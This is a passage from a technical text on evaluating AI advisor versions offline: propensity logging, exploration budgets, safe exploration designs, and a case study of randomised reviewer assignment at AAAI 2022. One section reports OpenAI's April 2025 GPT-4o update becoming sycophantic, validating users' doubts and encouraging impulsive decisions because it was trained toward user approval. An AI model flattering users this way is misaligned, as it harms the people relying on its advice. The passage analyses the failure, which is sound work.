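Tribbia built the simulated data to satisfy the method's assumptions, so the simulation shows that the method works when those assumptions are true. One assumption is that, after adjusting for recorded characteristics, people who use the model for different tasks don't differ in activity for other reasons. The simulation's quality scores illustrate why this is demanding. Coding improved from 3.50 to 4.41 and creative writing from 2.79 to 3.77. The exposure of a user who spends 80% of the time on coding and 20% on writing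 therefore rises from 3.36 to 4.28. For a user with the opposite mix, exposure rises from 2.93 to 3.90.

The coder's exposure is higher throughout, but the writer gained slightly more from the new versions. The method therefore relies mainly on a lasting difference between coders and writers, and only a little on what the releases changed. If coders are more active because they use the model at work, their extra activity could look like an effect of quality. Controlling for earlier activity helps but may not remove the whole difference. Comparing each user's change in activity with their change in exposure would rely more on what the releases changed. In Tribbia's simulation, though, a simple linear version of that comparison recovered only 69% of the effect.

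Researchers can also use release dates to look for sudden changes in a trend. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, did this with WildChat, a collection of conversations from a site that offered access to OpenAI's GPT models. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' own messages. The trend turned downward at all three version switches they could test. They treat this as early evidence because other changes around the same dates may have caused the downturns.

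### When users change their questions

If a new version changes what people ask, it changes the contexts in the log as well as the answers, so an operator could misread even a randomised release. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives an example of two email-writing models with 100 users each. Every user starts with a routine request, and both models produce a usable draft 90% of the time. The old model's usable drafts are mostly generic, while the new model's are mostly excellent. Users who get an excellent draft return with a difficult request, those who get a generic one make another routine request, and the rest leave.

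| Second request | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Routine requests received | 80 | 10 |
| Difficult requests received | 10 | 80 |
| Usable drafts, routine | 90% | 90% |
| Usable drafts, difficult | 30% | 70% |
| Usable drafts overall | 83.3% | 72.2% |

The new model is at least as good at both kinds of request, but its overall success rate in the second round is 11.1 points lower. Li separates such a difference into the effect of the model on a fixed set of requests and the effect of the change in requests. On the old model's mix of second requests, the new model would succeed 87.8% of the time, a gain of 4.4 points. The new model's harder mix lowers that rate by 15.6 points.

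A benchmark with fixed questions measures the first of these effects, while a randomised release measures their sum. Both measurements are valid, but an operator who counts usable answers could reject the better model. Measuring an outcome per user, such as whether they miss a payment in the next six months, avoids this problem because each user counts once, however many questions they ask. The earlier method of comparing only contexts where two versions disagree is safe for a user's first question. Later questions may reflect the version's earlier answers, so comparing the versions on those questions would mean comparing different kinds of users.

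People may also adapt too slowly for a short test to detect a benefit. If an old version handled hard tasks badly, its users will have learned not to ask for them, and they will rarely try them on a better version at first. This may have affected the Fable 5 study, where developers had the model for only three days before losing it. Hua found no sign that developers gave new models harder work in the week after an upgrade, but relied on indirect evidence, such as the length of their descriptions.

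### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the new version was too agreeable. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on April 28.

OpenAI had run an A/B test on a small number of users before the release. The test measured whether users rated answers as good or bad, which answers they preferred, and how they used the model. The results were favourable. Automated evaluations were also generally good, but none of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released the model anyway because the users in the test seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong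 decision.

Both versions had real users, so missing alternatives weren't the problem. The test may well have measured users' approval accurately, but approval was a poor measure of whether the advice was good for them. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

For this update, OpenAI had also added users' ratings to the signals it used to train the model, and it then used the same kind of ratings to judge the result in the A/B test. Training that makes a model better at winning approval tends to raise its score on such a test whether or not its advice improves, so the favourable ratings were weak evidence of anything beyond user approval.

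The problem was harder to foresee because the update combined the new training signal with other changes, including to memory and to how recent the model's data was. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company's early view was that together they may have made the model more sycophantic. Randomising features one at a time wouldn't reveal an effect that appears only in combination, so an operator also needs to test the complete version.

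For debt advice, a version that agrees with whatever the user wants to do would probably get better ratings within days, while any missed payments would take months to appear. If users have agreed to it, the operator could keep a random group on the old version for those months. With 10,000 people in that group and far more on the new version, the difference in success rates would have a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. Tribbia notes that many companies are unwilling to keep such groups, because maintaining an old model is expensive and gives customers inconsistent service. OpenAI was able to withdraw its update within days because the problem was visible in the conversations. A rise in missed payments six months later would be much harder to notice without a group still using the old version.

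## Sizing and targeting an exploration budget

Releasing a new version of the advisor provides evidence only about advice that at least one version gives. If no version recommends savings to users with high interest rates, the operator can find out how those users would fare with that advice only by recommending savings to some of them at random. The exploration budget is the number or share of answers set aside for this.

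### Reward and coverage on a recommendation page

Where the budget goes can matter more than its size. In the simulation by Douglas and colleagues mentioned earlier, the target policy chose evenly among the ten best of 10,000 items. The best item succeeded about 10% of the time, and each later item succeeded 1% less often than the one before it, so the target policy's value was about 0.095. In this setting, 1,000 records from a narrow logging policy were as useful as 100,000 from a uniform one.

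If the logging policy chooses uniformly among all the items, about one of 1,000 records will contain one of those ten items. That record has a weight of 1,000, so the estimate is 1 if the recommendation succeeded and 0 if it failed. With 100,000 records, about 100 contain one of the ten, and the standard error is about 0.03.

The hundredfold saving depends on already having fairly good estimates of the items' success rates. Uniform logging would have needed about a million records to match a narrow policy that used exactly the target's ten items. But the narrow policy ranked items by noisy estimates, and with as much noise as the paper's appendix describes, it would include fewer than half of those ten on average. The missing items would bias the estimate of the target's value downwards however many records the operator collected.

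For outcomes of 0 or 1 and a single context, the variance of inverse propensity scoring is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_{\mathrm{IPS}})=\frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2}{\pi_0(a)}\,q(a)-V^2\right]$$

where q(a) is the success rate of answer a. The sum is large if the target policy often gives an answer that the logging policy rarely gives, so the log has to cover the target's answers. It also grows with the success rate, because only successes add anything to the estimate, and each adds its full weight. The operator therefore has to balance coverage of the target's answers against extra records of the answers that succeed most.

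An operator who knows neither the target nor the success rates can only guard against the worst case. That case is a target policy that always gives the answer with the lowest propensity, when that answer always succeeds. The variance per record is then 1/π₀(a) − 1. Making the lowest propensity as high as possible means making all of them equal, which is why uniform logging is best when nothing is known. If the operator knows the target but not the success rates, running the target policy itself is the best protection. If both are known, Douglas and colleagues prove that the best logging policy is

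$$\pi_0^*(a\mid x)=\frac{\pi(a\mid x)\sqrt{q(a,x)}}{\sum_{a'}\pi(a'\mid x)\sqrt{q(a',x)}}$$

In one of their examples, one answer succeeds 90% of the time and another 10%, and the target policy gives the better answer 10% of the time. The best logging policy gives it 25% of the time. Compared with logging under the target policy, this lowers the variance per record from 0.148 to 0.112 and raises the success rate during logging from 18% to 30%. They prove that the best logging policy never does worse than the target policy on either measure, though both could still do worse than the present assistant.

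The square-root rule is specific to plain inverse propensity scoring. Suppose the target policy chooses with equal probability between an answer that works for 80% of users and one that works for 20%. The rule gives them two-thirds and one-third of the log, respectively. If the operator instead codes failures as 1 and successes as 0, the shares swap. A doubly robust estimator with a good outcome model would do best with equal shares, because the two outcomes are equally variable.

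When the target gives a single answer, as "always say B" does, the rule implies that the best log is one in which every user receives that answer. The operator would therefore have to deploy the policy to evaluate it. An operator who won't do that has to decide how many users may receive B.

### How many randomised answers a comparison needs

The answer depends on the smallest difference worth detecting. If the log already contains plenty of A outcomes, the number of B answers needed is

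$$n_B=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

where δ is the difference in success rates and σ² is the variance of the outcome. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 gives the test 80% power, meaning that it will detect a real difference of size δ 80% of the time. For a two-point difference around a success rate of 50%, σ² is 0.25 and the formula gives about 4,900.

If a share e of users hears B, the operator needs n_B/(e(1 − e)) conversations in total:

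| Share who hear B | Conversations needed | Users who hear B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4,910,000 | 4,910 |
| 1% | 495,000 | 4,950 |
| 10% | 54,500 | 5,450 |
| 50% | 19,600 | 9,800 |

The main drawback of exploring in only a small share of conversations is that it takes longer. Exploring at 1% takes 25 times as many conversations as an even split for the same precision, but only half as many users hear the untested advice.

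These figures assume one conversation per user. If users return, the operator should randomise users instead of conversations, because the outcome, a missed payment, belongs to the user and not to any one conversation. A user who hears A on Monday and B on Tuesday provides little evidence about either.

Detecting a given difference takes the most answers when the success rate is 50%. Near 80%, about 3,100 B answers are enough to detect a difference of two percentage points, and detecting one point takes four times as many. With the hundred B answers in the original debt-advice log, only differences of about 11 points or more could be detected reliably. Adjusting for recorded facts that predict outcomes reduces these numbers somewhat.

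### Spending the budget where the grader and the assistant disagree

The operator often wants to know whether to follow the grader, and most random answers don't help decide that. If the grader scores the assistant's own advice highest, following the grader changes nothing.

Wan, Kveton and Song (2022), in *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison*, derive a design for exactly this kind of comparison. Let b be the present policy, π the new one and π₀ the policy that collects the data. When the operator has no information about outcomes, they minimise

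$$\sum_a\frac{\left(\pi(a\mid x)-b(a\mid x)\right)^2}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}$$

which is proportional to an upper bound on the variance of the estimated difference. An answer that both policies give equally often contributes nothing. Without a safety limit, the best propensities are proportional to the size of the difference between the policies.

In the paper's example, the present policy gives three answers 40%, 10% and 50% of the time, and the new one gives them 10%, 40% and 50%. The best log contains the first two answers equally often and never the third. In an A/B test with half the users on each policy, half the records would contain the third answer, which doubles the bound.

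Suppose the grader prefers savings to the card in one debt-advice conversation in twenty. If the operator explores in conversations chosen at random, only one randomised answer in twenty is relevant. The operator then needs about 98,000 randomised answers to get 4,900 relevant ones, which takes almost ten million conversations at a 1% exploration rate.

The operator can avoid most of this by scoring both kinds of advice before replying and randomising only when savings advice scores higher. Randomising the same 1% of all conversations then covers a fifth of those in which the two policies give different advice. The comparison needs about 6,100 randomised answers from 613,000 conversations, a sixteenth as many as without targeting. As with two model versions, the result applies only to users who would get different advice from the two policies. A two-point gain for these users raises the overall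 success rate by a tenth of a point.

The calculation also assumes only one alternative. If the grader recommends savings for some users and debt consolidation for others, one sample can test whether following the grader helps on average. Finding out which recommendations help requires a separate sample of this size for each.

### Designs that limit the harm

Many companies explore by usually following their current policy and occasionally choosing uniformly at random among all answers. If they choose at random 1% of the time, the average success rate can't fall below 99% of its current level, even if every random answer fails.

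*Safe Data Collection for Offline and Online Policy Learning* (Zhu and Kveton, 2021) shows that a log with the same guarantee can be more informative. Zhu and Kveton require the logging policy to achieve at least a fraction α of the current policy's success rate, whatever the true success rates are. Every answer must therefore keep at least a fraction α of its current propensity, because it might be the only one that works.

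Their method, water-filling, first reduces every propensity to its minimum. It then gives the freed probability to the rarest answer until that answer is as common as the next rarest, raises those two together, and continues until no freed probability is left. The table shows the method applied to their example with α = 0.8.

| Policy | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Largest possible weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
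| Present policy | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 10 |
| 80% present, 20% uniform | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.55 | 6.8 |
| Largest uniform share that meets the limit | 0.205 | 0.315 | 0.48 | 4.9 |
| Water-filling | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 3.8 |

Zhu and Kveton prove that no policy within the limit has a higher minimum propensity than water-filling. With only two answers, though, water-filling has no advantage over the best uniform mixture. Suppose the debt assistant answers A 99.9% of the time and the operator sets α at 0.99. Both methods raise B's propensity to 1.1%. Choosing uniformly 1% of the time raises it to only 0.6%, because half of the random answers are A.

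Information about outcomes can loosen the limit much more. The original log contains a hundred B answers with an 80% success rate, so the operator can drop the worst-case assumption that savings advice might fail for everyone. B's true success rate is at least 72%, based on a 95% interval, and A's is at most about 78.3%. With these bounds, the operator can give B to about an eighth of users under the same 99% guarantee. The guarantee then holds only with high probability, and only if B works as well for the new users as it did for those hundred.

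In tests on images of handwritten digits, Zhu and Kveton used this kind of information to design logs that were nearly as informative as those without a safety limit, and the designs never broke the limit.

Wan and colleagues use the same kind of limit on loss as Zhu and Kveton, but they design for one planned comparison rather than any future target. Their simulations used ten answers, 500 new records and 100 old ones, with results averaged over 2,000 runs. Their design had smaller errors and more power than either a mixture of the two policies or Zhu and Kveton's design, and it rarely exceeded the limit by more than a negligible amount. When the permitted loss was very small, A/B tests and uniform exploration were slightly more accurate, but they exceeded the limit.

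For a near-deterministic advisor with one serious alternative, these designs are nearly the same. Each gives B as often as the limit allows and A the rest of the time. The operator gains more by choosing the right conversations, or by finding evidence that justifies a looser limit, than by choosing among the designs.

### Buying records from existing versions

An operator that already runs several versions can leave them unchanged and decide how many records to collect from each. Biswas and Zhu (2026), in *Adaptive Budgeted Data Acquisition for Robust Off-Policy Evaluation from Multiple Loggers*, propose a method for this when the price of a record depends on the version. After collecting a few records from each version, their algorithm estimates how much one more record from each would reduce the largest variance among the target policies. It buys from the version with the greatest reduction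 per unit of cost, then repeats. If the combined log covers some relevant answer too thinly, it buys from the least-used version instead.

The final estimate divides by an answer's average propensity across all the records' versions, so the answer needs a propensity above zero in only one version.

Biswas and Zhu tested this on simulated outcomes modelled on an HIV trial with four treatments and 2,139 patients. They invented five logging policies with prices from 1 to 8. The best plan took 81% of the records from the cheapest policy and none from the most expensive, which chose treatments uniformly. With a budget of 12,000, the algorithm's error matched that of a plan based on the true variances. Its error was 11% to 18% lower than those of three simpler plans: following one fixed plan based on early estimates, spending equally on each policy, and using only the cheapest policy. In a separate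 simulation, changing the prices so that a nearly uniform policy cost 2 instead of 16 raised its share of the best plan from zero to 74%.

The method has no safety constraint apart from the budget, though an operator could count each version's expected harm to users against that budget. All five logging policies in each test gave every action a reasonable probability, so the safeguard against thin coverage was never needed. The tests therefore don't show how well the method works when most versions never give the advice in question.

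### Using the grader's scores to choose what to explore

Targeting disagreements uses a grader to decide where to test that same grader, but this doesn't by itself bias the estimate for the users it covers. The operator computes the scores before the outcomes exist, and importance weights correct for unequal propensities as long as they are known and above zero. The new outcomes also avoid the bias that comes from choosing answers by their scores, because the score's error affects which advice the operator tests but not what happens to users afterwards.

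But noisy scores can waste records. Suppose the target policy chooses evenly between two savings plans, and each works for 80% of users. The ideal log also splits evenly, with a variance of 0.16 per record. If the grader scores the plans at 0.9 and 0.1, the square-root rule gives 75% of the log to the first and 25% to the second. The variance rises to 0.43, so the operator needs 2.7 times as many records for the same precision.

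Douglas and colleagues recommend shrinking each score towards the average for its context:

$$\tilde q(a,x)=(1-w)\,\hat q(a,x)+w\,\bar q(x),\qquad w=1-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\hat q,r)}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat q)}$$

If the scores vary only because the true success rates do, the covariance equals the variance and w is 0, and if they are pure noise, the covariance is zero and w is 1. In the example, w = 0.5 changes the scores to 0.7 and 0.3, which makes the split about 60 to 40 and lowers the variance to 0.20. In their simulations, shrinkage chosen this way sometimes made the estimate more precise than running the target policy would have.

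They suggest estimating w from old logs that weren't used to train the scoring model. This is unsafe with a near-deterministic advisor because w could be close to 0 even if the grader's comparisons of A with B were pure noise. The advisor's logged outcomes are a weak test of a grader for the same reason. The operator should estimate w from randomised answers, and shrink heavily until there are enough of them.

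Shrinkage doesn't help where the grader and the assistant make the same mistake. Suppose the assistant recommends the card to renters and the grader scores it higher, although savings advice would raise this group's success rate by ten percentage points. If the assistant explores only where the two disagree, the log will never contain the data needed to detect this. The remedy is to give the alternative a small minimum probability in every case, as some health apps do when they randomise their suggestions.

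In the targeted example, the operator could add 1,200 savings answers, spread evenly over the 95% of conversations where the grader and the assistant agree. Each of these users would have about a 0.2% chance of getting savings advice. At a 50% success rate, the operator would have 80% power to detect an average effect of four points. If renters were a tenth of these users, about 120 of them would get the advice, and the operator would have roughly a 60% chance of detecting their ten-point gain. This minimum amount of exploration can reveal large errors that the grader and the assistant share, but it will miss many small ones, and it works only for the alternatives that the operator includes.

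### Pricing the budget as expected loss

The price of exploration is the outcome that users are expected to lose because they received an explored answer:

$$L=n\,\mathbb{E}_x\left[e(x)\left(q(A,x)-q(B,x)\right)\right]$$

Here n is the number of users and e(x) is the share of users in context x who hear B because of exploration. With 4,950 explored answers, L is about 100 extra missed payments if B is two percentage points worse than A, and about 500 if B is ten percentage points worse. If B is better, L is negative.

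The expected loss from a trial is usually far less than a worst-case safety limit allows. A guarantee to keep at least 99% of a 78% success rate permits a fall of 0.78 points across all users. If B is two points worse and 1% of users hear it, the overall rate falls by 0.02 points. The limit protects users if the operator is badly mistaken about B, but the expected loss is more useful for deciding whether a trial is worthwhile.

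To compute L before the trial, the operator has to state how it expects B to compare with A. Suppose its best guess is that B is one point worse, with a standard deviation of three points. The expected loss is then about 50 missed payments. The trial would measure the difference with a standard error of 0.7 points. If the operator combined the result with its earlier judgement and adopted B whenever B looked better, the missed-payment rate among later users would fall by 0.73 points on average, or about 7,300 missed payments per million users. This reduction would offset the expected loss after about 7,000 later users.

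The losses and gains fall on different people, so a favourable total doesn't settle whether the operator may randomise the advice. A plain count of missed payments may also understate the harm, since missing one is worse for someone with no reserves. The operator can give more weight in L to the losses of users without reserves, or leave those users out of the trial and accept that its results won't apply to them.

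Delayed outcomes also affect the budget. At 10,000 conversations a day, a 1% trial would finish in about 50 days, months before the first six-month outcome. The operator couldn't stop early if B was harmful, so it should budget for the loss from the full trial. It could instead give B to 500 users and wait for their outcomes, which would be enough to detect an effect of about six points before exposing anyone else. The delay also limits adaptive methods. Biswas and Zhu's algorithm updated its estimates after every ten records, but a debt-advice operator would learn nothing new about missed payments for six months.

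### Recording the propensity when the answer is drawn

An operator that randomises its own advice can know every propensity exactly, provided the system saves it at the time. In the simplest arrangement, the system lists the permitted kinds of advice, calculates their probabilities, draws one, and saves the draw with all the probabilities. The model then writes an answer that recommends the chosen advice, so no one has to estimate the probability of a whole text.

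Reconstructing the probabilities later is risky because they depend on the grader's version, the exploration rate and the context when the advice was given. Suppose the system gave savings advice a 20% chance, but an updated grader would give it 10%. An analyst who recalculated the probability with the updated grader would weight each user who received that advice by 10 instead of 5, twice the correct weight.

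The model may also fail to follow the draw, so the log should record both the advice drawn and the advice the user saw. The operator should compare users by the advice drawn. Discarding the failures would undo the randomisation if they were more common for some kinds of users, such as those with complicated debts. If the model recommends the card in 10% of the cases where savings advice was drawn, a two-point effect will be measured as 1.8 points, and the trial will need about 23% more users to detect it.

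Any filter that can block savings advice should run before the draw. If it runs afterwards, the log may show a 20% propensity for users who could never have received that advice, and checking the recorded propensities won't reveal the positivity violation.

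## Randomised reviewer assignment at AAAI 2022

An operator can sometimes learn about alternatives without adding randomness for that purpose, because the system already randomises for another reason. Large computer-science conferences use software to assign papers to reviewers, and investigators have found rings of reviewers who manipulated the assignment to praise one another's papers. Some conferences responded by making the assignment partly random. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (Saveski, Jecmen and colleagues, 2023) uses the resulting records to estimate how well other assignment rules would have worked.

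### A cap on every reviewer-paper pair

The software gives each reviewer-paper pair a similarity score, which is meant to predict how good the review would be and serves as the grader here. Without randomisation, the software picks the assignment with the highest total score, so a reviewer who can raise their score for a friend's paper is likely to be assigned that paper.

Jecmen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Manipulation in Peer Review via Randomized Reviewer Assignments*, proposed a limit. The organisers choose a cap q, and no reviewer may have more than that probability of getting any particular paper. A linear program, a standard method for maximising a sum under constraints, then finds the best probabilities:

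$$\max_{P}\ \sum_{r,p}P_{rp}S_{rp}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_r P_{rp}=\ell,\quad \sum_p P_{rp}\le k,\quad 0\le P_{rp}\le q$$

P is the probability that reviewer r gets paper p, and S is the similarity score between the reviewer and the paper. Each paper needs ℓ reviews, and no reviewer takes more than k papers. Pairs with a conflict of interest have a probability of zero. The software draws one assignment at random so that each pair has probability P of being included.

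Suppose a paper needs one reviewer, the candidates score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, and the cap is 0.52. If all three have room for another paper, the first gets it with probability 0.52, the second with probability 0.48, and the third never does. The expected score falls from 0.90 to about 0.85.

The program outputs the propensities, so nobody has to estimate them. A rule that always chose the second reviewer would give that review a weight of 1/0.48, or about 2, compared with 1,000 for savings advice in the original debt-advice log. The conference draws only one assignment, but that assignment includes hundreds or thousands of reviews.

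The probability of each reviewer-paper pair is enough to estimate an average. The variance of that estimate also depends on how often any two pairs occur together, and there is no simple formula for that. Saveski and colleagues therefore simulated the assignment a million times and counted how often pairs occurred together.

### The two venues and the rules compared

The data came from the 2021 Workshop on Theory and Practice of Differential Privacy (TPDP) and from AAAI 2022, one of the largest conferences on artificial intelligence. The AAAI analysis covered only the assignment of senior reviewers to first-round papers.

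| | TPDP 2021 | AAAI 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 95 | 8,450 |
| Reviewers | 35 | 3,145 |
| Reviews per paper | 3 | 1 |
| Cap on each pair | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Weight on text similarity | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Reported expertise | 1 to 4 | 0 to 5 |
| Reported confidence | 1 to 5 | 0 to 4 |

The outcomes were the expertise and confidence that reviewers reported for each paper. Both venues based their scores partly on text similarity, which compares the paper with the reviewer's own publications. TPDP based the rest of the score on bids, in which reviewers say how much they want to review a paper. AAAI based the rest on overlap in subject areas, then adjusted the result for bids. In AAAI's basic formula, an "eager" bid raised a score of 0.5 to 0.84, and a "not willing" bid cut it to about one millionth.

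Saveski and colleagues varied the weight on text similarity from 0 to 1, the cap from 0.4 to 1 (no randomness), and, at AAAI, the strength of positive bids.

The logs could not cover all of these rules. With a cap of 0.52, every paper at AAAI needs at least two possible reviewers, so at least 16,900 of the 26.6 million possible pairs must have a positive probability. The linear program is unlikely to go far beyond that minimum, because every extra pair is usually a worse match. In the example above, a rule that ignored bids might prefer the third reviewer, who can never appear in the log. Structural violations of positivity therefore remained despite the deliberate randomness, and they increased as the new rule moved away from the old one.

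Some reviews were also missing because reviewers didn't submit them. When a reviewer submitted none, Saveski and colleagues assumed the reason was unrelated to the match and filled in the average outcome. When a reviewer submitted only some, they treated the missing ones like positivity violations, since a reviewer may skip the papers that fit worst.

### Filling the gap

Suppose that a new rule at the workshop would take 20% of its reviews from pairs that the log doesn't cover, and that average expertise in the other 80% is 2.7. The covered reviews contribute 0.8 × 2.7 = 2.16 to the new rule's average. The rest of the average depends on what the analyst assumes about the missing reviews.

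| Assumption | Expertise in missing reviews | Average for the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case bounds | 1 to 4 | 2.36 to 2.96 |
| Mean imputation | 2.7 | 2.70 |
| Model | 2.9 | 2.74 |
| Monotonicity | 2 to 3 | 2.56 to 2.76 |
| Smoothness, constant of 30 | 2.7 to 3.3 | 2.70 to 2.82 |
| Smoothness, constant of 300 | 1 to 4 | 2.36 to 2.96 |

Mean imputation gives the missing reviews the same average as the covered ones. This is hard to defend here, because the old rule avoided those reviewer-paper pairs for a reason. A model instead predicts each missing outcome from the bid, text similarity and subject overlap, or from the pattern of scores across reviewers and papers. Saveski and colleagues fitted six models. All six predicted held-out reviews better than the overall mean did, but their estimates differed for rules far from the old one.

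One pair is a better match than another if it is at least as high on every component of the score and higher on at least one. Monotonicity assumes that the better match has at least as much expertise. In the example, every missing pair is a better match than some logged pair with an expertise of 2 and a worse match than some logged pair with an expertise of 3, so its expertise must be between 2 and 3.

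Smoothness is the Lipschitz condition from the Dane County case. Its constant, L, limits how fast expertise may change with the distance between two pairs' components. If each missing pair is 0.01 away from a logged pair with an expertise of 3, an L of 30 allows their expertise to differ by up to 0.3. An L of 300 allows a difference of up to 3, which covers the whole scale and gives the worst-case range again.

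Real reports violate both assumptions. Two reviewers with nearly identical scores may report an expertise of 2 and 4, a larger gap than a constant of 30 allows. Saveski and colleagues therefore used a second linear program to change the logged outcomes as little as possible to fit the assumption, and then to set the missing outcomes as low or as high as the assumption allowed.

They checked monotonicity on the logged reviews. When one of two reviewer-paper pairs was clearly the better match, its reported expertise was at least as high as the other's 79.8% of the time at TPDP and 76.4% at AAAI. These figures are less reassuring than they seem, because ties count as successes. If reviewers had chosen between two expertise levels by tossing a coin, the figure would have been 75%.

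### Choosing the smoothness constant

To choose L, Saveski and colleagues compared every two logged reviews and divided the difference in expertise by the distance between the reviewer-paper pairs, scaled so that the largest possible distance is 1. They set L to the values that fewer than 10%, 5% and 1% of these ratios exceeded, which were 30, 50 and 300 at TPDP and 30, 40 and 100 at AAAI.

This test is lenient. Expertise at TPDP can differ by at most 3, so with a constant of 30, any two pairs more than 0.1 apart pass automatically. The overall failure rate could therefore be low even if close pairs, which the bounds rely on, often fail. Half the missing pairs were within 0.0014 of a logged pair at TPDP and within 0.0011 at AAAI. At those distances, even a constant of 300 allows a difference of only about 0.4.

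Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, developed the smoothness method further. They point out that the condition should apply to average outcomes, since individual outcomes are noisy, and that combining the smoothing and bounding steps in one program had given looser bounds than necessary. Their method first fits a smooth model, q̂, to the covered contexts. The lowest possible average outcome in an uncovered context x is then

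$$\max_{j\ \text{covered}}\left[\hat q(x_j)-L\,d(x,x_j)\right]$$

where d is distance. Suppose the model predicts 3.0 for a covered context 0.01 away and 3.4 for one 0.05 away. With a constant of 30, the first implies a minimum of 2.7 and the second a minimum of 1.9, so the answer is 2.7. Uncovered contexts never tighten one another's limits, so a computer can evaluate the formula directly instead of solving a large linear program.

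They tested the method on records from Yahoo's front page, where the company had chosen articles uniformly at random. They discarded records to imitate a narrower policy, then evaluated policies that it didn't fully cover. Between 4% and 17% of the data points lacked overlap. With a constant of 1, the method's ranges were 73.5% to 91.5% narrower than worst-case bounds. Compared with an estimate from the uniformly chosen articles, the model's predictions alone overestimated the policies' value, while the ranges for larger constants overlapped with that estimate's confidence interval.

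Logged data can show that a constant is too small, but not that it is large enough for contexts outside the log. On a public classification data set, Khan and colleagues found that constants of 1 and 2 usually conflicted with the fitted model once there were 10,000 records, so the method returned no range. With a constant of 3, the range contained the true value 97% of the time.

### Text similarity and the cost of randomising

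At TPDP, raising the weight on text similarity from 0.5 to as much as 0.75 hardly changed the assignments. Saveski and colleagues found a significant improvement in reported expertise for weights between 0.75 and 0.9, even with worst-case bounds. Above 0.9, so many reviewer-paper pairs were missing from the log that the ranges became wide and the models gave different estimates.

At AAAI, the worst-case bounds were too wide to be useful. The other methods all indicated that low weights on text similarity gave worse assignments, but it was unclear whether raising the weight above the existing 0.75 would help. An earlier abstract of the work, *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer Review Assignment Strategies*, reports similar quality at AAAI for weights of 0.5 and 0.75. Some evidence also suggested that following positive bids more closely would raise expertise slightly.

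Removing the randomness made little difference to expertise. At TPDP, expertise stayed about the same for caps from 0.5 to 1, apart from a small rise near 0.75. At AAAI, it was slightly higher for caps of 0.6 or more. The similarity scores had implied a large loss from randomising at TPDP, so organisers who used those scores to choose a cap would have overestimated the loss.

To show that the method could detect a bad rule, Saveski and colleagues compared the assignments with the highest and lowest total similarity among pairs that the log covered. The table gives 95% intervals for average expertise, with smoothness bounds for reviews that nobody submitted.

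| Venue | Highest similarity | Lowest similarity |
|---|---|---|
| TPDP | 2.650 to 2.674 | 2.552 to 2.594 |
| AAAI | 3.476 to 3.481 | 3.340 to 3.344 |

The gaps are about 0.09 points at TPDP and 0.14 at AAAI. If the capped assignment was about halfway between these extremes, the loss from randomising was roughly 0.04 points at TPDP and 0.07 at AAAI.

These intervals are implausibly narrow. The published formula divides the variance of the average by the number of reviews, which that variance already accounts for. This would make the sampling error look about 17 times too small at TPDP and 92 times too small at AAAI, and the widths in the table are consistent with that. With propensities near 0.5, each review the new rule would use counts either about double or not at all. If the draws were independent, the standard error would be about 0.15 at TPDP and 0.04 at AAAI. The gap of 0.09 at TPDP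 could then easily be due to chance, and the AAAI gap would be borderline.

The same formula produced the intervals for text similarity, so the improvement at TPDP is less certain than Saveski and colleagues suggest. The small loss from randomising is uncertain too, since a loss of 0.2 points could go undetected with a standard error of 0.15. If reported expertise had a standard deviation of 0.9, self-normalised weights would have roughly halved the error at TPDP.

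### Self-reports and interference between reviews

Reported expertise is close to what text similarity measures, because reviewers tend to call themselves experts on papers that resemble their own. The TPDP result is therefore better evidence that text similarity finds experts than that it produces better reviews. Bids may affect things these outcomes don't measure, such as how carefully someone reads a paper they asked for. Colluding reviewers also have a reason to overstate their expertise. Some conferences ask other reviewers or senior organisers to rate the written reviews. Those ratings would be a better measure of review quality, though they can be biased too.

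The estimates also assume that the quality of a review doesn't depend on who else reviews the paper or what else the reviewer has to read. The first part is plausible, because reviewers usually can't see other reviews until they have submitted their own. The second is doubtful, because a TPDP reviewer had eight or nine papers and may report less expertise on an unfamiliar paper when the others are familiar than when they are all unfamiliar. A new assignment rule changes the whole batch, but importance weighting treats each review separately. Saveski and colleagues didn't test whether a reviewer's other papers affect a review.

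In debt advice, the answer one user gets rarely affects another user's payments. But if the assistant sent people to a free counselling service with few places, recommending it more often would lengthen the queue. The success rate from a small random sample would then overstate how well the recommendation would work if many more users received it.

### Capping how often an advisor gives one answer

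Earlier peer-review experiments at conferences could each compare only a few designs, and some needed many extra reviews. A capped assignment lets organisers evaluate many rules afterwards, including ones nobody had thought of at the time. For example, *Traditional statistical representations outperform generative AI in identifying expert peer reviewers* (2026) compares ways of finding experts, and a capped log could help test whether its preferred methods would produce assignments with higher reported expertise.

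A log can't show the effect of something that the randomisation left unchanged. Random assignment of papers alone could not have shown how a policy on using language models affects reviews, so *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) reports a separate experiment at the ICML conference, which randomly gave some reviewers a permissive policy and others a conservative one. Among 940 papers with reviews from both groups, the permissive group's reviews were 199 characters longer on average (95% interval 44 to 354), but the policy had little effect on scores, confidence or quality.

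An advisor could use a cap in the same way. Suppose the debt assistant can't give any one kind of advice more than 90% of the time in any context. It then gives card advice 90% of the time and savings advice 10%, and no weight exceeds 10. Out of 100,000 conversations, 10,000 recommend savings, enough to estimate the success rate of "always say B" with a standard error of 0.4 percentage points. The operator can use the same log to evaluate savings advice only for renters, or only for users below any chosen interest rate. If renters are a tenth of users, the standard error for them is about 1.3 points.

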